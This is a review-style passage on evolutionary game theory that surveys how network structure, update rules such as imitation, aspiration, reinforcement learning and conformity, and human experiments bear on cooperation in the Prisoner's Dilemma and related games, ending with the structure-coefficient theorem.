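In *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012) found that when individuals play a Prisoner's Dilemma on a network where everyone has the same number of neighbors, the population as a whole behaves as if it were playing Snowdrift, in which cooperators and defectors can coexist. When the number of neighbors varies, the population behaves as if it were playing Stag Hunt, in which a large initial group of cooperators can succeed but a lone cooperator fails.

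Li, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Temporality modulates the effect of network heterogeneity on cooperation fixation*, showed that the disadvantage for a lone cooperator can disappear if contacts change over time. An earlier version of the study, *Temporal networks provide a unifying understanding of the evolution of cooperation* (2023), describes the model, which has 200 players and an underlying network with an average degree of six. Only some links are active at any time, and this set, called a snapshot, changes after a fixed number of rounds. In each round, players add up their payoffs, and one of them updates by imitation under weak selection.

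Scale-free networks had a lower critical benefit-to-cost ratio than random regular networks when 30% of the links were active, but a higher one when 70% were active, as is also the case when the networks are static.

Li and colleagues explain the reversal by the time a strategy needs to take over. A lone cooperator is less likely to take over a static scale-free network than a static regular one, but when it does, it takes over sooner. This speed helps when links soon change, because cooperators can form a large group before the next snapshot breaks up their neighbourhoods. In dense snapshots, the difference in speed is smaller and no longer makes up for the lower chance of takeover. The same happens when snapshots last longer, because the network is then closer to static.

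Li and colleagues found the same pattern in records of real contacts at a conference, in a hospital ward, among students and in an office. The conference data cover 113 people over about two and a half days. They split the records into time windows and compared each with a random regular network that had the same number of links. A lone cooperator had a better chance in the real network than in the regular one when the windows were 30 minutes long, and a worse chance when they were six hours long. The same contacts can therefore appear to help or hinder cooperation, depending on the window length the modeller chooses.

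## What happens when players do not copy their successful neighbours?

Hubs and clusters of cooperators spread their strategy because neighbours copy players who earn more. But people often know what their neighbours do and not what they gain from it, and in several experiments players seemed to ignore their neighbours' payoffs even when they could see them. Some modellers have therefore studied rules that do not use those payoffs.

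| Rule | What a player uses | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best response | Its neighbours' current strategies | Switches to whatever pays most against them |
| Aspiration | Its own payoff and a target | Tends to switch when the payoff falls short of the target |
| Reinforcement learning | Its own past payoffs, sometimes also others' past actions | Repeats more often what has paid well |
| Conformity | Its neighbours' current strategies | Tends to adopt the more common one |

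### Best response

If a share x of a player's neighbours cooperate, the player earns x + S(1 − x) per neighbour by cooperating and Tx by defecting. Defecting always earns more in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperating always earns more in Harmony, so the network cannot affect the outcome of either game. The better reply depends on the neighbours only in Stag Hunt and Snowdrift.

In *Promotion of cooperation on networks?* (2009), Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez simulated best response across the S-T plane on lattices, random graphs, small-world networks, scale-free networks and the complete graph. Each player revised its strategy with probability 0.1 per step, because a population that revises all at once can flip back and forth between full cooperation and full defection. When half the players cooperated at the start, the outcomes were practically the same on every network, apart from small steps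 in the level of cooperation in Snowdrift. These steps explain why Sysi-Aho and co-workers found gains in some Snowdrift games and losses in others. Over the whole Snowdrift region, average cooperation on the lattice equalled that of a well-mixed population.

The exception is Stag Hunt when the starting share of cooperators is not one half. If a third of a well-mixed population cooperates at the start, cooperators win in a quarter of the Stag Hunt region. On lattices with four or six neighbours they win in half of it, the same as when they start at one half. If two thirds cooperate at the start, the lattices harm cooperation, reducing the part of the region where cooperators win from three quarters to one half.

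The borders of clusters explain this. With S = −0.6 and T = 0.2, cooperating is the better reply if at least 43% of a player's neighbours cooperate, so a well-mixed population that starts with one third cooperators ends in full defection. On a lattice with eight neighbours, a defector on a straight border has three cooperating neighbours (37.5%) and keeps defecting, while a cooperator on the border has five and keeps cooperating, so the border does not move. But if the border has a step, the defector in the corner of the step has four cooperating neighbours and switches. This moves the step along by one place, and the whole row switches to cooperation one player at a time.

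In one run with these payoffs, cooperators filled a 100 by 100 lattice in this way. In other runs, all the borders became straight or diagonal and the population froze as a mixture. This happened less often on larger lattices. Roca and colleagues found weaker effects in the same direction on random and scale-free networks, but could not explain them.

At a step, the defector compares its payoffs from cooperating and defecting when exactly half its neighbours cooperate, and it switches if 1 + S > T. Game theorists call the strategy with the higher payoff against an even mixture "risk-dominant". The same condition determines the outcome when players compare their payoffs with a target.

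### Aspiration

Under aspiration dynamics, a player compares its payoff with a target, called its aspiration level, and is more likely to switch strategy the further its payoff falls below the target. Even a satisfied player sometimes switches, so neither strategy ever takes over permanently. Researchers therefore ask which strategy is more common in the long run.

Mathematicians had shown that, on regular networks under weak selection, the more common strategy is the same as in a well-mixed population. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proved this for every network, even when links differ in strength and players have different targets and react differently to payoffs below them. The more common strategy is the risk-dominant one. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, where T is above 1 and S is below 0, that strategy is always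 defection.

Under aspiration dynamics nobody copies, so neighbours do not share a strategy through common ancestry. When selection is very weak, each player switches strategy almost at random and independently of the others, so on average half of anyone's neighbours cooperate. In the donation game, a cooperator then earns b/2 − c per neighbour and a defector earns b/2, on any network. Cooperators are therefore slightly less satisfied and switch slightly more often. If players average their payoffs, cooperators make up about 49.9% of the population on any network when c = 1, the selection strength is 0.01 and the switching rule is the Fermi function.

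The network has no influence here partly because players barely react to the game. Zhou and colleagues warn that the result may not hold when selection is strong.

Cooperators can become the majority if cooperators and defectors aspire to different payoffs. In the donation game, the defectors' target must be more than c above the cooperators' target, and this condition is again the same on every network.

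Imitation is much more sensitive than aspiration dynamics to how individual players react to payoff differences. On the 112 connected networks of six nodes, changing one player's reaction was enough to shift the threshold for cooperation under imitation, whereas under aspiration dynamics the threshold stayed the same even when all six players reacted differently.

### Seven rules on the same networks

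In *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma*, Cimini and Sánchez (2014) compared seven update rules in one model. Each player cooperates with a probability that starts at a random value and changes under the rule. They ran the model on four artificial networks of 1,000 players with ten neighbours each on average: a lattice, a random graph, a scale-free network, and a random graph redrawn every round to represent a well-mixed population. They also used two real networks, one from email traffic at a university and one from users of an encryption program. The table gives the outcomes for T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, which is the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1.

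| Rule | Uses neighbours' payoffs? | Cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replicator rule | Yes | None, except a little on networks with hubs |
| Fermi rule | Yes | None, except a little on networks with hubs |
| Moran-like rule | Yes | Survives on every fixed network, at different levels |
| Unconditional imitation | Yes | Survives on every fixed network, at different levels |
| Voter model (copy a random neighbour) | No | About 50% on average on every network |
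| Best response, in small steps | No | None on any network |
| Reinforcement learning | No | 30–40% on every network |

The reinforcement learners also have a target for their average payoff per neighbour. If a player exceeds it, the player becomes more likely to repeat its last action, and otherwise less likely. Suppose the target is 0.5 and 28% of neighbours cooperate. A defector then averages 0.42 and a cooperator −0.08, so both become less likely to repeat their last action. Defectors miss the target only narrowly but are more numerous, so the shifts towards and away from cooperation roughly cancel at this share. The calculation ignores chance differences between neighbourhoods, which may be why it gives slightly less cooperation than the simulations. The shape of the network hardly matters because the calculation depends only on the share of cooperating neighbours.

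Cimini and Sánchez concluded that network reciprocity is generally absent when players ignore their neighbours' payoffs. Their evidence comes from three such rules, but only reinforcement learning could have revealed an effect of the network in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Best response leads to defection there on any network, and the voter model ignores the game altogether. The conclusion also does not extend to all games, because the outcome of best response depends on the network in Stag Hunt.

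### Players who reciprocate and plan ahead

Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi (2019), in *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties*, found an exception within the Prisoner's Dilemma. In their model, players of the donation game never see their neighbours' payoffs. Defectors always defect. Cooperators cooperate with neighbours who do the same, but when a neighbour defects, they stop playing with it for a few rounds before trying again. About once every 20 rounds, a player predicts what each strategy would earn over the next few rounds if its neighbours did not change strategy, and picks the better one.

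If players look only one round ahead, they are playing best response and everyone defects. Players who look further ahead can take into account that defecting drives partners away. Suppose a player has one cooperating partner, who would stay away for a round after being cheated. Over two rounds, defecting earns b and cooperating earns 2(b − c), so cooperating is better if b > 2c.

For a player who looks very far ahead, the threshold follows from a short calculation. Let P be the share of rounds in which a cooperator gives a persistent defector another chance and loses c. A player with k neighbours, of whom m cooperate, earns m(b − c) − (k − m)cP per round by cooperating and mbP by defecting. Cooperating pays more if

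b/c > 1 + (k/m) × P/(1 − P).

With the standard settings of Dercole and colleagues, P is about 0.2. A player with one cooperator among four neighbours then prefers to cooperate if b/c exceeds about 2.0, while a player with one among eight needs a ratio above about 3.1. Cooperation therefore spreads more easily from a few cooperators when everyone has few neighbours, as it does under death-birth updating. In simulations of 1,000 players who looked two to five rounds ahead, starting from 1% cooperators, cooperation took over on lattices, random graphs and scale-free networks when b/c was large enough. The required ratio also rose when the average degree doubled from four to eight.

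The formula also implies that the network matters mainly while cooperators are rare. It contains only the ratio k/m, so if half of a player's neighbours already cooperate, the threshold is about 1.5 for any number of neighbours.

This resembles a Stag Hunt because reciprocity and foresight change the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma. With b = 3 and c = 1, the long-run payoffs in the calculation correspond to S = −0.1 and T = 0.3, which make the game a Stag Hunt. A network can then help cooperators by letting a few of them meet each other often, even if no player knows what the others earn.

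### Learning from experience on a network

Recent work on Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, supports the same conclusion. A Q-learner estimates the long-run payoff of each action in each situation it distinguishes. After every round it moves the relevant estimate towards the payoff it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. It usually picks the action with the higher estimate and occasionally tries one at random.

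In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) placed 32 such learners on networks and had them play the donation game with b/c = 5 against randomly chosen neighbours. Each learner observed only its own payoffs and its current opponent's previous action. On random graphs with more than about six neighbours per player, most runs ended in complete mutual defection, while sparser networks sustained more cooperation.

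Their explanation is that some learners come to copy their opponent's last move. Against such an opponent, steady cooperation yields a higher payoff than steady defection. But a learner with many neighbours seldom meets the same kind of opponent several times in a row, so defecting has fewer consequences. Cimini and Sánchez's reinforcement learners could not copy an opponent's last move, because each had a single probability of cooperating and did not react to what a particular neighbour had done.

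Moving links to random places also increased mutual defection, although the average number of neighbours stayed at four. Son and colleagues attribute the increase to shorter paths, along which defection spreads faster. Moving links also destroys triangles, so the experiment does not separate the effects of the two changes.

In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026) studied learners who see how many of their neighbours cooperate. The game was a mild Prisoner's Dilemma (T = 1.1, S = −0.1), and the lattice held 2,500 players. Cooperation was highest with three neighbours per player and declined as the number of neighbours rose to twelve. On scale-free networks, it peaked among players with four neighbours, and hubs almost never cooperated. This reverses the pattern under imitation, where hubs sustain cooperation.

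Ku and colleagues argue that three or four neighbours give a player enough information to detect reciprocity without overloading it. A player with k neighbours has to learn what to do in k + 1 situations, so a hub with 50 neighbours has 51 to learn, most of which it rarely meets. Adding neighbours changes the network and also makes learning harder, so we cannot attribute the peak to the network alone.

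Learners who know less than this do not form stable clusters. In *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule*, Du, Li and colleagues (2026) studied learners on a four-neighbour lattice who remember only their own last action. Cooperation stayed low until part of the reward came from reputation, which rises each time a player cooperates. This reward encourages cooperation directly, so it would probably work without a network too. The clusters that formed under it were looser than those under imitation.

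### Conformity

Hubs also lose their role when players follow the majority. Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues (2026), in *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks*, combined conformity with imitation in a public goods game, in which a factor r multiplies contributions. Each player looks at one random neighbour and copies it with a probability that has two parts. One part rises with the neighbour's payoff advantage. The other is the share of the player's own neighbourhood, including the player, that uses the neighbour's strategy. The weights on the two parts differ between players.

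On a ring where everyone has four neighbours, conformity helped cooperation. Without it, cooperators dominated at r = 4 and above, but lone defectors survived because they earned more than the cooperators around them. Even a little conformity made these defectors switch to cooperating. On a small-world network, conformity barely changed the average level of cooperation.

On a scale-free network, conformity harmed cooperation. A conformist hub tends to follow the majority of its poorer neighbours instead of ignoring them. When payoffs and conformity had equal weight on average, cooperation at r = 3 was well below its level without conformity. When payoffs had an average weight of only one eleventh, about half the runs at r = 3 and above ended in full cooperation, almost regardless of r, because conformity favours whichever strategy is more common and both strategies started at 50%.

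These players still give some weight to their neighbours' payoffs, so the results do not contradict Cimini and Sánchez. But they show that the network can matter a great deal when players give payoffs little weight. With the same strong conformity at r = 3, cooperators always took over the ring.

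## What have experiments with people on networks found?

Simulations can run under any update rule, so they cannot show which rule people follow. Several research groups have therefore used volunteers instead of simulated players.

The experiments have similar designs. Each volunteer plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same anonymous neighbours for a few dozen rounds, choosing each round whether to cooperate or defect with all of them. After each round, volunteers see what their neighbours did and often what they earned, and at the end they receive money for their points. In a control treatment, the experimenters reshuffle everyone's position after every round, which keeps the number of neighbours the same but prevents lasting clusters of cooperators. If the network promotes cooperation, players with fixed neighbours should cooperate more than those in the control.

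### Sixteen students on a lattice

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues had 400 biology students play a donation game with b/c = 3 in groups of 16. Each group was arranged on a four-by-four lattice whose opposite edges joined, so everyone had four neighbours. Two cooperators earned €0.30 each, and two defectors earned €0.10 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned €0.40 and the cooperator earned nothing.

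Fifteen groups kept the same neighbours for 25 rounds, and ten groups got new ones every round. Cooperation started at 70.0% with fixed neighbours and 70.6% with changing ones, then declined in both treatments, with no significant difference between them. Stable clusters of cooperators did not form.

Traulsen and colleagues mainly aimed to measure the update rule. At first, 62% of choices matched unconditional imitation. The share that did not match fell by about 4% per round, from 38% to about 15% by round 25. The researchers explained these mismatches by assuming that players sometimes choose at random. A random choice between two actions matches imitation half the time, so their fit implies that 76% of choices were random at the start and 30% at the end. In simulations with this much randomness, cooperation was almost the same with fixed and changing neighbours.

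Players also changed strategy when no neighbor had a different strategy to copy. Defectors surrounded by defectors cooperated in the next round 25% of the time. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 28% of the time, although this figure is based on only 45 cases. *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), a commentary on the experiment, argued that these changes prevent cooperation over the time spans that experiments can cover.

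### Moody cooperators

Sixteen players leave little room for clusters, so Grujić, Fosco and colleagues put 169 volunteers on a 13-by-13 lattice, with eight neighbours each, in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (2010). Mutual cooperation paid 7 cents, a defector got 10 cents from a cooperator, and every other outcome paid nothing. This is Nowak and May's game with T = 1.43, where a straight border of cooperators advances under unconditional imitation. When they simulated unconditional imitation on the same lattice, cooperation either vanished or came close to 100%, depending on the starting conditions.

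Cooperation among the volunteers began above 50% and fell within about 25 rounds to a roughly constant level. In a control phase of 60 rounds with changing neighbours, it stayed around 20%. When the same people then played 58 more rounds with fixed neighbours, cooperation began at 32% and fell again, ending close to the control level.

More than 70% of all actions matched what the best-paid neighbour had done, but this is weak evidence of imitation because matches are common when there are only two actions. Grujić and colleagues randomly reassigned the players' recorded sequences of actions to places on the lattice a thousand times and found about as many matches. In a questionnaire, no player reported having copied the best-paid neighbour.

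Players who had cooperated in the previous round were more likely to cooperate again the more of their neighbours had also cooperated. Players who had defected were unlikely to cooperate, and having more cooperative neighbours did not make them more likely to. Grujić and colleagues called this behaviour "moody conditional cooperation".

In the first phase, 125 of the 169 players reacted to their neighbours, 41 always or mostly defected, and 3 always or mostly cooperated. In the last phase, the numbers were 91, 69 and 9.

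### A lattice against a network with hubs

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 1,229 pupils from 42 schools in the Spanish region of Aragón played at the same time in December 2011. The researchers placed 625 pupils on a 25-by-25 lattice with four neighbours each, and the other 604 on a network where the number of neighbours varied from 2 to 16. The payoffs were again in the ratio 7 to 10 to 0. The pupils played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 59 with changing ones.

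Cooperation followed nearly the same curve on both networks, falling quickly from about 60% to 40% and then slowly to about 30%. With changing neighbours, cooperation was low from the first round, but the pupils had already played 51 rounds by then, so experience may explain part of that difference.

Pupils on both networks followed the moody pattern, and the payoff differences they saw did not predict their choices. A few pupils cooperated in more than 70% of rounds, while a sizeable group cooperated in fewer than 20%.

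Simulations had suggested that hubs would greatly help cooperation, but this experiment did not fully test that idea. The screens showed each neighbour's payoff per link, so that nobody could guess how many neighbours the others had, and hubs help little in simulations where players compare payoffs per link. Pupils with many neighbours did not cooperate significantly more or less than others, but this comparison is weak because very few pupils had many neighbours.

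### The measured rule in a model

Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, built a model from the behaviour that Grujić and colleagues had measured. In the model, a moody player cooperates with probability 0.38 + 0.62x after cooperating and 0.15 − 0.1x after defecting, where x is the share of the player's neighbours who cooperated in the last round.

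| Neighbours who cooperated | Chance of cooperating after cooperating | Chance of cooperating after defecting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38% | 15% |
| Half | 69% | 10% |
| All | 100% | 5% |

In a well-mixed population made up only of moody players, if a share x cooperates in one round, a share 0.15 + 0.13x + 0.72x² cooperates in the next. Starting from 60%, cooperation drops to 49%, then 38%, and eventually settles at 21%, close to what Grujić and colleagues observed.

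The simulations had 10,000 players and mixed moody players with others who cooperated in either 80% or 20% of rounds, whatever their neighbours did. For any given mixture, cooperation reached the same level on a lattice, on a random graph, on a scale-free network and in a well-mixed population. The network affected how earnings were spread among players and had a slight effect on how fast the population settled.

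The table suggests why clusters cannot grow under this rule. Unlike defectors in Nowak and May's model, moody defectors do not copy the cluster's high earners, and those next to a cluster are slightly less likely to cooperate than those surrounded by defectors. Cooperators at the cluster's edge also often stop cooperating. When half their neighbours cooperate, 31% defect in the next round.

Payoffs affect the model only through the four numbers fitted to a single game, so it cannot predict what would happen if the payoff for cooperating were higher. Its makers acknowledge this serious limit. The model shows that the network does not matter as long as people follow this rule, but it does not show that they follow it in every game. It also leaves out the slow decline in cooperation among the Spanish pupils, which Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute to moody players who gradually turn into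 defectors.

To explain why people might follow moody conditional cooperation, *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) compared several ways in which strategies could evolve. The rule was evolutionarily stable only under reinforcement learning.

### Rings where cooperation held

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, offered another explanation for the failures. The theory predicts that a network helps cooperation only if b/c exceeds the number of neighbours k, and most of the experiments did not meet this condition.

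The experiments placed players on rings. A cooperator gave up c = 10 points for each neighbour, and each neighbour received b points. In the first experiment, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds in groups of about eight, with two neighbours each and b/c = 6. Cooperation stayed high when positions were fixed and fell when players changed places every round.

In the second experiment, 1,163 online participants played for 15 rounds in rings of about 24. Both k and b/c took the values 2, 4 and 6, which gives nine combinations. In the three where b/c was above k, cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game, but in the other six it kept falling. Games with b/c equal to k ended with no more cooperation than those with b/c below k. The difference between games with b/c above k and the rest remained when Rand and colleagues controlled for b/c itself, so higher benefits alone did not explain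 it.

Cooperators also clustered where b/c exceeded k. They had noticeably more cooperating neighbours than defectors did, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. When players' positions changed every round, cooperation declined even with b/c above k.

The players also behaved less randomly in the favourable games. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected in the next round 5.1% of the time when b/c was above k, and 14.1% otherwise. Rand and colleagues suggest that the high exploration rates in the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues came from students who correctly judged the game to be unfavourable. If so, people change their rule with the payoffs, and a model with a fixed rule leaves this out.

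### Which experiments met the condition?

Some of the games have payoffs that do not split into a benefit and a cost. For these, the theory gives an equivalent ratio, (1 + T − S)/(T − S − 1), which equals b/c in the donation game. The payoffs 7, 10 and 0 give a ratio of 5.67, which is less than the number of neighbours in the experiment by Grujić and colleagues (eight) but more than the number on the Spanish lattice (four).

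The Spanish experiment is therefore the main exception. Rand and colleagues discount it because it had only one run on each network and because school pupils may experiment more than older players. The first objection is fairly weak, since 625 players on a lattice make up many separate neighbourhoods, and cooperation fell in the same way on both networks. The second is a conjecture about the pupils.

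Rand and colleagues name one other exception, an experiment by Kirchkamp and Nagel with b/c = 5 and four neighbours. The players did not know the payoffs of the game and had to infer them from the results of each round, which may have led them to try out different choices.

In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) had 144 participants, mostly students, play 50 rounds on four-by-four lattices. They chose payoffs that met the condition b/c > k, with b/c = 5 and k = 4. Based on the results of Rand and colleagues, Grujić and Lenaerts expected 45–60% cooperation. Cooperation started at 50% but fell to between 30% and 40%, and defectors earned significantly more than cooperators.

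This result is weaker evidence against the theory than it appears, because the death-birth threshold is above k in small populations. On a four-by-four lattice, the threshold is 7. The table compares each experiment on a regular network with the threshold for its size.

| Experiment | Network | k | b/c or equivalent | Threshold at that size | Did cooperation hold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
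| Traulsen and colleagues | Lattice of 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 | No |
| Grujić and colleagues | Lattice of 169 | 8 | 5.67 | 8.7 | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | Lattice of 625 | 4 | 5.67 | 4.04 | No |
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | Rings of about 8 | 2 | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| Rand and colleagues, online | Rings of about 24 | 2 | 4 or 6 | 2.2 | Yes |
| Rand and colleagues, online | Rings of about 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | Yes |
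| Grujić and Lenaerts | Lattice of 16 | 4 | 5 | 7 | No |

(The "yes" for the online rings is based on a test that pooled the favourable combinations.) With this correction, the threshold gives the wrong prediction only for the Spanish lattice in the table. But the correct predictions all come from small rings, and only one of the favourable combinations had more than two neighbours. *Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) cites a review of earlier experiments which concluded that the network has no significant effect once players have more than two neighbours. None of the experiments here used a large network with b/c well above k, which would be the most informative test.

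### Do people copy successful neighbours?

Even if b/c > k predicts when people cooperate, the reason may differ from the one in the theory, which assumes that players copy their neighbours according to payoff. Dercole and colleagues say that the rule seems to work although its justification does not. They also doubt that copying is sensible on a network, because a successful neighbour may have quite different neighbours of its own. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* (2025) likewise describes imitation as less plausible when players face different partners.

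The experimental evidence on imitation is mixed. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data from the groups of 16 students. Defection almost always had the highest payoff nearby, so anyone who defected for any reason seemed to be imitating. Still, imitation was slightly more common than chance would produce, a statistically significant difference.

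They also found the moody pattern, both with fixed and with changing neighbours. Finding it with changing neighbours is odd if the pattern is a form of reciprocity, since people cannot reciprocate with those they are unlikely to meet again. By contrast, behaviour on the larger lattice of 169 players had changed markedly once neighbours changed. The reanalysis fitted three rules to the students' choices: unconditional imitation and the Fermi rule, both with random exploration, and moody conditional cooperation. In simulations, a lattice did not help cooperation under any of these rules, even in much larger populations.

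Grujić and Lenaerts tested imitation more directly by showing neighbours' earnings to 80 participants and hiding them from the other 64. Those who saw the earnings tended to switch to the action of a more successful neighbour, and were more likely to do so when the gap in earnings was larger. Their odds of cooperating were about 28% lower than the other group's. This estimate treats all 7,200 decisions as independent, although each person made 50, so it probably overstates the certainty. A comparison by player rather than by decision found no significant difference in cooperation.

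If the effect is real, imitation worked against cooperation. Defectors earned more in this game, so copying success meant copying defection.

People may also cooperate above the threshold for reasons other than copying. Rand and colleagues point out that when b/c exceeds k, a cooperator needs only one cooperating neighbour to come out ahead. With four neighbours, cooperating costs 40 points. One cooperating neighbour returns 60 points if b/c = 6, for a profit of 20, but if b/c = 4 it returns 40, which only covers the cost. If people cooperate as long as they end up no worse off than if everyone defected, they would behave as the threshold predicts.

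This account does not fit the Spanish games. A cooperator in those games lost nothing to a defector, so a single cooperating neighbour always left the cooperator better off than if everyone had defected. Yet cooperation fell to about 20% with eight neighbours and 30% with four. Cooperation also fell on the lattices of Grujić and Lenaerts, where a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earned 5 points, compared with 4 if everyone defected.

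Another possibility is that people learn from their own payoffs. In the simulations in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, players with two neighbours cooperated more on a fixed network than on a reshuffled one when b/c was 6, but not when it was 2. This matches the experiments, even though the simulated players did not copy each other.

Reciprocity is harder to exclude, because players with fixed neighbours can reward and punish each other over many rounds, and reshuffling removes this opportunity along with the clusters. Rand and colleagues reply that cooperation failed in earlier experiments that also had fixed neighbours, so repetition alone is not enough. But reciprocity also works better when benefits are high and neighbours are few, as in the model by Dercole and colleagues, where the required b/c rises with the number of neighbours. The ring experiments cannot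 distinguish reciprocity from clustering, because both would increase cooperation in the same games.

### Who sits where, and who can leave

Changing only the shape of a fixed network has usually had little effect on cooperation. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) had groups of 24 people contribute to shared pools on five networks, ranging from separate, fully connected groups to a random regular graph. They expected people to contribute more when their neighbours were also each other's neighbours, but the network had no significant effect. Rand and colleagues estimated that this game had an effective b/c of only 2.67, with five neighbours per person, so the theory would not have predicted cooperation.

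Results have been better when the experimenters chose who occupied the hubs. In *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness* (2025), volunteers played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. The first stage identified the responders who cared most about fairness. When these people occupied the hubs in the second stage, the proposers around them made fairer offers. The experiment tested fairness rather than cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it suggests that a network's effect can depend on which people hold which positions. Models with identical players leave this out.

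Letting people choose their partners can also help sustain cooperation. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, found that cooperation stayed high when players could change their links often, because they dropped defectors and sought out cooperators. Cooperation declined when players could change their links only rarely.

Moving around is not a substitute for choosing partners. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) let people playing a Prisoner's Dilemma move on a grid with empty places, and found no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds, once the cooperators at the edges stopped tolerating exploitation.

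## Does any result hold across update rules and networks?

Experiments have not settled which update rule people follow, so results that hold across many rules and networks are valuable. Several exist, but most establish only the form of a law, and the numbers in it still depend on the rule and the network.

### One inequality for many populations

Consider any game between two strategies, A and B. Two A players earn a each and two B players earn d each. When an A player meets a B player, the A player earns b and the B player earns c. (Here b and c are payoffs, not the benefit and cost of the donation game.) Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009), in *Strategy selection in structured populations*, proved that weak selection favours A if

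σa + b > c + σd.

The number σ (sigma) depends on the network, the update rule, the population size and the mutation rate, but not on the payoffs. In this model, each newborn has a small probability of taking a random strategy, and selection favours A if A players make up more than half of the population in the long run. When mutations are very rare, this means A has a higher fixation probability than B.

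When selection is weak, the average share of A differs from one half by a linear function of the four payoffs, so the condition must have the form k₁a + k₂b > k₃c + k₄d. If the update rule treats the two strategies alike, swapping their names cannot change the condition, so k₁ = k₄ and k₂ = k₃. Dividing by k₂ leaves a single number, σ = k₁/k₂.

The theorem assumes that the chance of each change varies smoothly with the payoffs when selection is close to zero. It also assumes that the rule distinguishes the strategies only by their payoffs, and that A does not do badly in a game where the only payoff is what A earns against B. This last assumption fixes the direction of the inequality. Death-birth updating, birth-death updating and the Fermi rule satisfy all three assumptions. Unconditional imitation and best response fail the smoothness condition because any difference in payoff, however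 small, can decide what a player does. The replicator rule fails it too, because the chance of copying a neighbour is zero until the neighbour's payoff equals the player's own, and only then starts to rise.

On the S-T plane, the inequality becomes T − S < σ. The boundary is therefore a line with the same slope for every rule and network that the theorem covers, and σ only shifts it. For the donation game, this gives a critical benefit-to-cost ratio of (σ + 1)/(σ − 1), so the threshold for that one game determines the result for all games with two strategies.

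| Population | σ | Critical b/c |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well-mixed, 100 individuals | 0.98 | −99 |
| Regular graph of 100, birth-death | 0.98 | −99 |
| Any network, aspiration dynamics | 1 | Infinite |
| Star, death-birth | 1 | Infinite |
| Large regular graph, four neighbours, imitation | 1.4 | 6 |
| Large regular graph, four neighbours, death-birth | 1.67 | 4 |
| Large ring, death-birth | 3 | 2 |

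In a Stag Hunt with S = −0.7 and T = 0.8, for example, T − S is 1.5. With four neighbours each, death-birth updating favours cooperation in this game and imitation favours defection. (Ohtsuki and Nowak's modified payoff matrix leads to the same values of σ for large regular graphs.)

The theorem does not require a network. Tarnita and colleagues also apply it to a model in which each individual has a whole-number trait and plays only with others who have the same number. An offspring's number occasionally differs from its parent's by one. In a large population σ can reach 1 + √3, or about 2.73, which corresponds to a threshold of about 2.15.

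σ does not describe the population's dynamics. Nowak and colleagues limit its use to determining which strategy is more abundant in the long run, and Tarnita and colleagues note that whether two strategies can coexist depends on all four payoffs. σ also depends on the mutation rate, as well as on the network and the update rule. On a ring of five individuals under death-birth updating, σ is 1.4 when mutations are rare but about 1.27 when a fifth of newborns take a random strategy, which raises the threshold from 6 to about 8.4.

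Weak selection is the larger restriction. According to *Evolutionary game theory*, the outcomes under strong and weak selection are not comparable. Under strong selection, the form of the inequality can fail. When players mix unconditional imitation with a little random copying on a lattice of degree 8, the boundary of cooperation is 2T − S = 3. Because T counts twice as much as S, no value of σ can reproduce this boundary.

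### Where one number is not enough

Tarnita and colleagues proved that σ exists but gave no general method for finding it. *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory* (McAvoy and Wakeley, 2020) gives one for any fixed network. Most of the calculation is finding how likely each pair of individuals is to share a strategy without selection.

They also showed that the condition needs more than a single number when payoffs depend on position. Suppose a cooperator produces one good worth 10 and divides it equally among its neighbours. A cooperator with two neighbours gives each of them 5, while a hub with 50 neighbours gives each 0.2. Unless everyone has the same number of neighbours, the game differs from link to link, and the condition needs separate coefficients for each pair of positions. The mutation rate can determine whether selection favours producing such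 goods.

Larger groups need more coefficients too, one for each possible number of cooperators among a player's partners. *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs* analyses three-player games on a large ring. Let aⱼ be a cooperator's payoff when j of its two partners cooperate, and bⱼ a defector's. Weak selection favours cooperation if a₁ + a₂ > b₁ + b₀. The payoffs a₀ and b₂ do not appear because, on a ring divided into blocks of cooperators and defectors, no cooperator sits between two defectors and no defector sits between two cooperators.

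### Familiar rules as settings of one rule

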